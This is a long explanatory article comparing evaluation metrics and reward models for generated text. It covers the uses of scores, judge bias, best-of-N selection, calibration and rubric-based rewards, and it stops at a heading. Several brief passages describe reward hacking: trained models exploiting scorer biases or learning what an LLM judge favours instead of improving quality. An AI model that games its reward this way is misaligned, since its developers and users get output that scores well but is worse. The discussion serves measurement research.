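# Evaluation metrics and reward models: how they differ in design, use, training and testing

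## What evaluation metrics and reward models are

Evaluation metrics and reward models are programs that score generated content, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer, so both can be called "scorers". Their scores should agree with human judgment of quality. People read a metric's score to find out how good a system is, or which of two systems is better. Reward models instead provide scores that a training procedure uses to change the system, or that a selection step uses to pick one of several outputs.

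COMET is an evaluation metric, a neural network that predicts how humans would rate a translation. It compares the translation with the source and with a reference, meaning a human-written or otherwise trusted answer. In an example from Hugging Face's *Metric Card for COMET*, the German source is "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden", the translation is "The fire could be stopped", and the reference is "They were able to control the fire". The translation scores 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a word-for-word copy of the reference scores 1.0. The 0.19 is harsh, since most English speakers would accept the translation. According to *Running COMET*, the manual from Unbabel, which develops the metric, the software averages each system's scores over all the sentences in a test set, then runs significance tests on the gap between systems. The card's other example sentence scores 0.92, so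 a test set of just these two would average 0.555. Evaluators report the average and leave the translation system unchanged, so one unfair 0.19 among a thousand sentences hardly matters.

Now suppose the same output turns up during training. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a set-up in which COMET was one of several scorers that supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate. The reward is 1 if the output follows the required format and −1 if it does not, plus a quality score between 0 and 1. "The fire could be stopped", in the right format, would get a reward of 1.19. Training algorithms of this kind usually compare the reward with a baseline, such as the average over several attempts at the same sentence. If that average is 1.6, the algorithm adjusts the model to make this wording less likely next time. The model therefore moves away from an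 acceptable translation without anyone needing to look at the score. If COMET also scores thousands of other sentences too low in the same way, the model's overall style changes too.

### Policies, preference pairs and judges

This kind of trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to collect more of it. The system's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a system imitates human examples and so depends on their number and quality.

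For text, the policy is the language model itself, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out. An action is the choice of the next word, and the reward arrives only once the sentence is complete. Training minimizes

L = −E[r(w₁, …, w_T)],

the negative of the average reward r over the sentences w₁ … w_T that the model would produce. The obstacle is that a score such as word overlap has no slope for ordinary training methods to follow. Ranzato and colleagues built on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that does not need one. It samples a complete sentence, obtains the reward, and raises or lowers the probability of that sentence according to how far the reward lies above or below a baseline. The scorer can be a black box. This is why a developer can plug an existing metric into training without altering a line of it, whether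 or not that is a good idea.

Human comparisons can supply the reward when no suitable metric exists. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label that says which is better. Such pairs are usually turned into a scorer with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The model gives A about a 73% chance of winning whether the scores are 3 and 2 or −7 and −8, because only the difference matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute reward therefore has no probabilistic meaning. This is fine for ranking two answers to one prompt but awkward for publishing a score. Newer COMET models, by contrast, have scores scaled so that a value near 1 indicates a high-quality translation, according to Hugging Face.

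People can also use a reward model without changing the policy. Best-of-N means generating N outputs for a prompt and keeping the one the scorer rates highest. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google's translation research team, describes a large-scale example. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced 128 translations of each source text, and the team used a learned metric, MetricX-24, to select the best as training examples for smaller models.

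An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) presented an early one, GEMBA, a metric that prompts a GPT model for a quality rating without giving it any worked examples. GEMBA outperformed the other automatic metrics on a 2022 test set that covered three language pairs and had expert error annotations. An LLM judge can also contribute to a reward. The TranslateGemma team used one to mark passages that did not sound like a native speaker's work, and made the marks part of the reward.

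### The same model in either role

That project used MetricX-24 to select training examples, supply a reward, and produce the headline results. MetricX scores run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so the team used 5.0 minus the score as the reward. A translation that scored 1 received a reward of 4, and one that scored 7 received −2. For the largest model, the reported average MetricX score over 55 language pairs improved from 4.04 before the extra training to 3.09 after it.

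That second number may overstate the improvement, because training rewarded the model for low MetricX scores, among other things. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* includes two other checks. COMET-22, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators also marked errors in the output for ten language pairs. For the largest model, they found an improvement in seven pairs, practically no difference in the two with German as the target, and a decline from Japanese to English, where the error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4. These checks suggest that most of the gain is real, which MetricX scores alone could not have shown.

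The terms "evaluation metric" and "reward model" describe how a scorer is used, and nothing in the software marks it as one or the other. The model card for Unbabel's *wmt22-comet-da*, the 2022 version of COMET, gives evaluation as the intended use. But Unbabel also distributes a command that uses COMET to pick one translation from a list of candidates, and a scorer that picks outputs is being used as a reward model.

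The intended use should determine the design, data and tests, so metrics and reward models often need different ones. A metric that ranks ten systems can misjudge many individual sentences and still be useful, provided its errors affect all ten about equally. A reward model's random errors also tend to average out over a long training run, but the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias. The data differ because a metric has to work on the systems people want to compare, whereas a reward model has to work on whatever the policy produces after training has changed it, and those outputs aren't available when the human judgments are collected. Agreement with humans about the order of whole systems is good evidence for a metric, but much weaker evidence for a reward model, which usually has to rank several answers to the same prompt.

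### How the two fields developed

Metrics came before reward models. They were developed because human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed counting how many of an output's words and short phrases also occur in human references. Simple counting would give some absurd outputs high scores. Every word of "the the the the the the the" occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so that output would score a perfect 7 out of 7. BLEU therefore credits a word only as often as it occurs in a single reference, which lowers the result to 2 out of 7. The full score is the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short.

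The fire sentence is an acceptable translation, but it gets the lowest possible score under this scheme. Two of its five words occur in the reference ("the" and "fire"), as does one of its four word pairs, but none of its three-word sequences do, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Papineni and colleagues were aware of the problem, but noted that such zeros should be extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size, and that BLEU need only match human judgment on average over such a corpus. That is a sensible standard for a metric, but a reward is applied to one output at a time, and they never claimed that BLEU would match human judgment on individual outputs.

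*ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, counting the words, word pairs and sequences that a machine's summary shares with human ones. Researchers kept using overlap counts. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tallied the metrics in papers from 2017 to 2023 that its systematic search had selected. BLEU appeared in 69 papers and ROUGE in 46. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by meaning in context, appeared in 13, and BLEURT, which learned from human ratings, in 4.

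From about 2016, researchers began to use the overlap metrics as rewards. Developers trained models to predict the next word but judged them by BLEU or ROUGE on the whole text, so Ranzato and colleagues proposed training on those metrics directly. The difficulty was the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, and a model that starts by guessing at random will almost never produce one that earns a useful reward. They therefore started from a conventionally trained model and introduced reinforcement learning gradually. Their method beat the baselines on summarization, translation and image captioning, but higher scores did not guarantee better text. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes summaries from this kind of training that gained on ROUGE but were hard to read.

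Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, replaced word matching with a neural network trained on human ratings. For a while, they suggested an orderly route from evaluation metric to reward. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces this route for BLEURT. Its developers published it, the yearly shared task on translation metrics tested it against human judgments, and in 2021 another group tried it as a reward.

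The reward models behind today's chatbots grew out of work on Atari games and simulated robots, not text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short segments of a system's behavior and learned a reward from their preferences, instead of writing one by hand. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough to solve complex tasks, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it some new behaviors. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT extended it to instructions of all kinds in 2022. Metrics and reward models were now both used to score text, but there was little contact between the two lines of research. Stiennon's group checked how well ROUGE agreed with their human preferences, but Gehrmann observes that they used neither the newer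 metrics of meaning nor the existing collections of human preferences.

### How separate the fields are

Gehrmann also tried to measure the distance between the fields of evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges. In an analysis from October 2025, he took up to 300 papers per field per year from the Semantic Scholar database, covering 2021 to 2025. This gave roughly 10,000 citations per field and year, except for judges, which had only 8, 25 and 43 papers in 2023, 2024 and 2025, too few to conclude much. He assigned a cited paper to a field if its title or abstract contained one of that field's terms: "metric" or "metrics" for evaluation metrics, "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models, and "judge" for LLM judges.

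Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between research on metrics and research on reward models. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers, while around 15–20% of those in metrics papers went to other metrics papers. Reward-model papers also mainly cited machine-learning conferences and recent work. In 2025, the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for those cited by metrics papers.

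Gehrmann warns that the exact percentages depend on his keyword counting. He chose terms that would rarely produce a false match, but they miss some relevant papers. The word "metric" appears in neither the title nor the abstract of the BLEU and ROUGE papers, so a reward-model paper's citations of them would not count as citations of metrics work. BLEU's abstract does mention "skilled human judges", so citing it might even count toward LLM judges. The paper by Ranzato and colleagues, which trained a model by reinforcement learning, would count as a metrics paper because its abstract contains "metric" and none of the three reward terms. The true share of citations between the fields is quite possibly higher than the reported one. The 10% should also be compared with the 15–20% of citations that metrics papers give to their own field, since a large part of any bibliography concerns datasets,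 models and tasks.

Still, the general finding probably holds. Gehrmann got similar results with samples of 100 and 200 papers, and the pattern of conferences, which does not depend on the signalling terms, supports the same conclusion. He recommends that the fields share methods without merging.

### Tasks with answers that a program can check

For some tasks, neither kind of learned scorer is central. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can return 1 if the model's answer matches it and 0 if not. The average over a test set is the model's accuracy, and the same 1 or 0 can serve as the reward during training. Gehrmann sets these "verifiable rewards" apart from his argument because they require little more than string matching, while other tasks need a model of human preferences. Training on them can produce reasoning abilities that carry over to other tasks. A translation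 or a summary, however, has many acceptable versions and no answer key. A program can check part of such an output, as with the format reward of 1 or −1 in *Translation with Thought*, but judging whether "The fire could be stopped" is a good translation still requires a person or a scorer that approximates human judgment.

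## Deciding what the score will be used for

Anyone who needs a scorer for a task without an answer key should first decide how the scores will be used. A translation company might use them to rank two systems it could buy, track its own system from month to month, or send every translation that scores below 0.8 to a human editor. It might also generate eight translations of each sentence and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the scores to train its system. A scorer can do well at one of these jobs and fail at another, even if its scores agree closely with people's overall.

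### Prompt averages and deviations

Let s(x, i) be the score of output i for prompt x. It has two parts:

s(x, i) = m(x) + d(x, i),

where m(x) is the average score of all the outputs for that prompt, and d(x, i) is this output's deviation from the average. The prompt average largely reflects how hard the prompt is. The deviation shows how the output compares with the alternatives.

Suppose people and two scorers, P and Q, rate two outputs for each of two prompts. The last column gives the correlation with people's scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions.

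| | Prompt A, output 1 | Prompt A, output 2 | Prompt B, output 1 | Prompt B, output 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Scorer P | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Scorer Q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.95 |

Judged by correlation, scorer P looks excellent but picks the worse output for both prompts, while scorer Q looks very poor but picks the better output both times. The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, is the sum of a term for the prompt averages and a term for the outputs' deviations from those averages. For P these terms are 0.09 and −0.0025. People's average scores for the two prompts differ by 0.6, but their scores for two outputs of the same prompt differ by only 0.1, so the prompt averages largely determine the correlation.

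With a pass mark of 0.5, P becomes the better scorer, because it passes and fails the same outputs as people do, while Q gets all four wrong.

If system X wrote output 1 for both prompts and system Y wrote output 2, people's average scores would be 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. Q would give 0.55 and 0.45, which is the correct order and the correct gap, because the large errors in its prompt averages affect both systems equally and cancel. P would give 0.5 and 0.6, which is the wrong order. Q's errors cancel only because both systems answered the same prompts. If X had written both outputs for prompt A and Y both outputs for prompt B, people's averages would be 0.85 for X and 0.25 for Y, but Q would give 0.15 and 0.85.

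### Ranking systems

Ranking systems on shared prompts therefore depends on the deviations, as picking an output does, but ranking also gains from averaging. Suppose a scorer prefers the better system's output on 60% of prompts, and its errors are independent. On a single prompt, it is wrong 40% of the time. Over 500 prompts, the better system should win about 300 comparisons, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 11, and the chance that it wins half or fewer is about 4 in a million.

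Similar systems are harder to rank. If the better system writes the better output on only 70% of prompts, a scorer that is right about 60% of pairs will rate that system higher on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of prompts. With 500 prompts, the ranking has about a 96% chance of being right.

Averaging also helps real scorers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted as an LLM judge, agreed with the voter on only 65.7% of the pairs where the voter had a preference, but its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from human votes.

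Averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If a scorer adds 0.1 to every answer in a chatty style, and one system always writes that way, that system's average score will be 0.1 too high whether it is tested on 500 prompts or 5 million. Gera, Boni and colleagues (*JuStRank*, 2024) argue that tests of judges on individual responses usually ignore which system wrote each response, and so overlook bias for or against particular systems.

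Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chatbots. Human voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to do so on 6 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Some of these failures may be near-ties that more verdicts would settle, but if a judge prefers the wrong chatbot overall, more verdicts only make the wrong result more certain.

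How much a judge's bias damages a ranking depends on its direction. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's three chatbots 0.245 higher than the voters did. The voters had put those chatbots in the last three places, so Luna's bias worked against the human order. Flash-Lite was biased by 0.155 toward Google's chatbots and 0.125 toward OpenAI's, but these already held the top four places with the voters. Its bias mostly exaggerated the human order, which probably explains why it was one of the two best judges for ranking. With other chatbots in the test, the same bias could have distorted the ranking. Han and Kim note that Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may be weak evidence of how the model performs at its best.

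Using several judges is a common remedy. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas written by language models, recommends combining judges from different vendors because individual judges favor particular models. It also traces some bias to the instructions: asking a judge to reward clarity, brevity and structure favors OpenAI's o3. But a majority vote can remove only the biases the judges do not share. In Han and Kim's test, the majority vote of all five judges ranked the chatbots less accurately than either Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone.

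### Tracking one system and applying a pass mark

A company that tracks one translation system can tolerate a scorer that is always 0.1 too high, because the error cancels when it compares this month with last month. But the company has to keep the scorer and the prompts the same. If it scores whatever its customers submitted, the average can fall because the texts became harder. If the scorer is an LLM judge run by an outside provider, a new version of the judge can change the average even if the translation system hasn't changed.

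A pass mark requires a more accurate score than a comparison does, because there is no second score to cancel the error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five set-ups of Llama models on about 5,000 prompts. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the responses, and scores from GPT-5 stood in for their true quality. The judge's raw averages put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the right order, but they were not usable as measurements of quality. In 50 repeated runs, the 95% confidence intervals around the averages never contained the true value. Those intervals allow for random error only, so a larger sample would have made them narrower without moving them toward the true value.

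Calibration can correct judge scores. Landesberg and Narayan obtained trusted scores for a small share of the responses and fitted a curve that converts a judge score into the expected trusted score, which reduced the typical error of the averages by 72%. They fitted the curve to one system's responses, and it worked well for three others. The fifth system was instructed to write unhelpful, confusing answers, and the calibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank did not change, but an error that large could easily have lifted it over a pass mark. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the curve with 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new system.

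Win rates cannot replace an absolute score when setting a pass mark, because a system that beats a poor rival 90% of the time may still be bad. For this reason, Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, makes an exception for safety thresholds, although he generally prefers win rates to raw judge scores. Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model are no better suited to a pass mark, because training on preference pairs does not determine the average reward for each prompt.

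### Picking the best of several outputs

Selection gets no help from averaging, because each prompt is a separate decision. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied best-of-4 selection on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Two of the four candidate answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest score won, with a random choice in case of a tie. A stored label for each answer represented its true quality. The main result is the recovery rate:

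recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks),

where each term is the average quality of the answers picked. A judge no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, and a perfect one 100%. In the example above, scorer Q would reach 100% and scorer P −100%.

The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many developers would find acceptable. The correlation between their deviations from each prompt's average was only 0.27. The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picking. Differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation therefore mainly measured whether the judge could tell which prompts had received good answers, which doesn't help in choosing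 among the answers to one prompt.

Landesberg also derives the recovery to expect from a given within-prompt correlation ρ. The derivation assumes that quality and scores within each prompt are normally distributed, with no ties, and measures both in standard deviations from the mean. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of ρ × s. The highest of four scores is on average as far above the mean as the highest of four qualities, so picking by score captures a fraction ρ of the best possible gain. A correlation of 0.27 should therefore give 27% recovery. The observed 21.0% is six points lower, probably because of ties.

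Ties were common. The judge gave the same score to about 67% of the pairs of answers to one prompt, compared with 16% for the labels. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice among them was random. The scores crowd together, which seems to be a more serious problem than the coarse scale that Landesberg blames. Sood looked at 480 labeled answers from a public sample of the underlying dataset and found that 61% had a judge score of exactly 0.85. The judge used only about 20 different values, but in the study's own calculation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowers recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Some other judges' scores also crowd together. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested judges on solutions to research-level mathematics and found that two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much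 more of the scale.

One way to avoid ties is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs of answers that also had individual scores. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the individual scores were tied although the labels differed. Direct comparison produced a decision on almost all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its individual scores did not reflect.

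That large improvement comes from choosing between two answers, and it did not carry over reliably to four. In two small tests, Landesberg also had a judge compare every pair among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% for individual scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6%, compared with 79.8%. Direct comparison did better in a larger test on 3,741 prompts, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but hardly any of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons.

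The 7,000 pairs also included 500 easy control pairs, in which one answer was deliberately bad. The judge got nearly all of these right, so both recovery figures are higher than they would be for similar answers alone. Easy candidates can greatly inflate a judge's measured performance. When Landesberg added the bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

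A more fundamental limit is that the labels are scores from GPT-5, according to Landesberg and Narayan, who built the earlier dataset from which Landesberg took them. The study therefore measures agreement with another language model, and people might have preferred different answers. Landesberg doesn't say who or what produced the labels, and one passage implies that humans did.

It is also unclear which judge the study tested. Landesberg names GPT-5, but in the original dataset GPT-5 supplied the labels and GPT-4.1-nano supplied the judge scores. A correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for one model scoring the same answers twice, and GPT-5 achieved 79.8% recovery in the 40-prompt test, so the 21.0% may well come from the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. If so, the experiment on pairs may have changed the judge as well as the method, and some of the rise to 61.2% would come from using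 a stronger judge that had also produced the labels.

The general point holds despite these doubts, because the gap also appears with other judges. Landesberg tested five on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and each had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 was the best, at 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, with a recovery of 69.4%. Llama 3.3 was the worst, at 0.31 and 0.23, with a recovery of 18.6%. Ranking the five judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped two. The overall correlation therefore worked well for choosing among judges on the same candidates, but it was a poor guide to how much any of them would improve the output.

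Best-of-N usually draws all its candidates from one model, which may be even harder. In a pilot of this kind with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%. The 2.2% is a very rough estimate because the pilot used only 24 prompts.

Calibration helps a lot when scores are compared with a pass mark, but it does almost nothing when they are used to choose the best answer. A calibration curve that only rises keeps the scores in the same order, so the same answer is still chosen. When Landesberg applied such curves to the five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

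### Training

Training also depends on differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt. When the baseline is the average reward for that prompt, as in the fire example, adding 0.5 to all its scores changes nothing. When all prompts share a baseline, the same offset makes training noisier but does not change its direction on average.

Frick and colleagues tested which property of a reward model matters most for training. They used nine reward models to train copies of one Llama model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs best predicted how well its policy did, while how well it ranked whole systems had almost no relation to the outcome. Nine reward models and one training method are limited evidence, but the result fits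 the argument that a reward model can rank systems well because averaging hides its errors on individual pairs.

A reward model used for training should give equally good outputs the same score. This matters little in best-of-N selection, because it hardly matters which of them is kept, but in training even a meaningless difference in scores teaches the model to favor one output over the other. Some algorithms also divide each score's deviation from the prompt's mean by the spread of the prompt's scores. Four equally good answers with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 then receive rewards of −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term oversensitivity for scoring equally good outputs differently, found it in leading reward models, and proposes grouping outputs with similar scores so that they receive the same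 reward. Grouping creates ties, so it would make little sense for a scorer meant for best-of-N.

| Use | What the scorer must get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on shared prompts | The average difference between systems, without favoring one system's style | Prompt averages and many individual outputs |
| Tracking one system | Changes over time, with the scorer and prompts held fixed | A constant error |
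| Applying a pass mark | The absolute score, especially near the mark | The order of outputs far from the mark |
| Picking the best of several outputs | The best output for each prompt, with few ties at the top | Prompt averages and the order of the rest |
| Training | The direction and usually the size of differences within a prompt, including no difference between equally good outputs | Prompt averages |

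## Defining quality and choosing the form of the score

Even when designers know how people will use the scores, they must still decide what a high score should mean. Evaluation metrics usually measure one named aspect of quality. A metric for summaries might measure only attribution, meaning whether the source article supports the summary's claims. If other groups adopt the same definition, a score of 0.8 means roughly the same thing in every laboratory. But Gehrmann observes that definitions vary widely even for a popular measure like the "hallucination rate", the share of an output that the model made up. One team might count every claim that the source does not support, while another counts only false claims. A true fact from outside the article would count as a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

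A general reward model has no single aspect of quality to define, because it may have to score poems, computer code and medical advice, and also decide whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request. Whether a refusal is right often depends on the product and its owner's policies. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters trained a language model to follow a constitution, a written statement of principles for a model's behavior. They collected contested issues from over 100 countries and generated a policy for each. On Thailand's Marriage Equality Act, for example, the model must not refuse to answer merely because LGBTQ+ rights are a sensitive subject, and the reward penalizes such refusals, whereas a bank could reasonably want its customer-service chatbot to refuse.

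OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents of this kind. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they include objectives, prohibitions and strategies for resolving conflicts between rules. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm or being helpful. They estimated a weight for each criterion in use, then raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. They fine-tuned three models on the answers that scored highest under the new weights, and all three moved toward conservative positions, even on topics left out of the training. More accurate scoring would not settle which weights are right, because that is a question of policy.

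### Can public benchmarks compare reward models?

Gehrmann argues that, because of this dependence on policy, reward models tied to particular organizations are inherently not comparable, which casts doubt on public benchmarks that rank reward models in general. Such a benchmark typically contains several answers to each prompt, and a reward model passes if it gives the highest score to the answer labeled best.

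A benchmark's overall score can mislead when its labels follow a different policy from the reward model's owner. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers, and the labels on 200 of them depend on whether a delicate request should be refused. Reward model A orders 95% of the other 800 pairs correctly, but it perfectly follows its owner's refusal policy, which is the opposite of the benchmark's. It therefore gets all 200 refusal pairs wrong and scores 76% overall. Reward model B orders 80% of the pairs in each group as labeled, so it scores higher overall, although A is more accurate on the 800 pairs where the policies agree. Those 800 pairs still allow a fair comparison. Gehrmann himself relies on a shared task of this kind when he compares an older translation metric with language models on the translation part of a public reward-model benchmark.

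Gaebler and colleagues compared their constitution-based reward with five public reward models by having them all score the same answers. On a test of helpfulness and harm, their reward agreed with the five about as closely as the five agreed with one another when Google's Gemma 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3 graded the criteria. In a version of the reward that never counts a desirable behavior against an answer, the rank correlations with the public models were between 0.69 and 0.91. Agreement this high would be surprising if the reward models' standards of quality had nothing in common. But when OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B graded the criteria, the correlations in the main version were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on political questions, flattery and discrimination.

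These numbers are weak evidence against Gehrmann. Three of the five public models are from the Skywork family, so we could expect them to agree. The answers ranged from outright refusals to detailed help with harmful requests, and most organizations would rank those answers similarly. Finally, Gehrmann is mainly concerned with reward models that companies build for their own policies, which these five were not.

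Gehrmann's inference seems right in a weaker form. One overall number cannot rank reward models built for different policies, but results by category can rank them on tasks where the organizations want the same thing. Gehrmann also asks developers to be open about the policies their scorers enforce. A benchmark could then test whether a reward model's scores match its developer's stated policy, which is fairer than testing them against another organization's policy.

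### Rubrics as a measure and as a reward

A rubric breaks a broad idea of quality into criteria narrow enough to check one by one, which gives a general scorer some of the clarity of a specialized metric. HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025) uses rubrics for evaluation. It pairs 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics as a training signal.

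Let w_k be the points for criterion k, and let z_k be 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it does not. The usual score is a weighted sum divided by the highest possible total:

score = Σ w_k z_k / (sum of the positive w_k).

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is risky. Two of the criteria are worth 5 points each, one for applying the formula correctly and the other for recommending about 150. Suppose a third criterion deducts 4 points for recommending the full 780. (The real rubric instead deducts 1 point for failing to mention the risk.) An answer that calculates 780 correctly and then recommends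 all of it would score (5 − 4)/10 = 0.1.

| Answer | Formula (+5) | Safe dose (+5) | Full dose (−4) | Usual score | Score with credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780, recommends 150 | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calculates 780, recommends 780 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Only advises asking a specialist | No | No | No | 0 | 0.29 |
| Recommends 780 without calculating | No | No | Yes | −0.4 | 0 |

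The last column uses a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). An answer earns 4 points for avoiding the fault, and the highest possible total becomes 14. This would be a poor choice for a published score, since an answer with no medical content gets 0.29. It makes little difference in training, because for this prompt the second score is always (10 × the first + 4)/14, which keeps the answers in the same order. If the algorithm subtracts the prompt's mean and divides by the spread, both scores give identical rewards.

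Raising negative scores to 0 matters more. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench as doing this for every answer. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can score below zero, and the official procedure limits only the average to between 0 and 1. Two conversations with scores of −0.4 and 0.6 would average 0.3 under the first description and 0.1 under the second. If a developer used the first version as a reward, recommending an overdose without any calculation would get the same score as harmlessly recommending a specialist, so training would not favor the harmless answer.

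Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative points by wording criteria about faults positively, for example as "The response avoids misinformation". They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% when an LLM judge rated each training answer from 1 to 10 without a reference answer or rubric. It scored 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge saw a rubric that a language model had written from the reference. Training with human-written rubrics gave a similar score of 34.8%, while machine-written rubrics made without references gave 32.0%.

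The weighted sum may matter less than the list of criteria. The best method overall gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating. In a separate comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria for typical mistakes made no difference. A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. These results call for caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench tests, so the models may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. A relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, does not have this problem.

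Developers who don't trust hand-set weights can estimate them from human ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 48 existing metrics and newly generated criteria, then uses regression on fewer than 100 ratings to choose and weight the most useful ones. For product descriptions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the combined metric had a rank correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for the judge alone. The method is less dependable than the paper's summary suggests. For travel plans, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the judge alone. That dataset has only 72 examples, which is probably too few to estimate weights well.

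Rubrics can also work alongside the program-checked rewards used in mathematics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used program checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### Whether to use a reference

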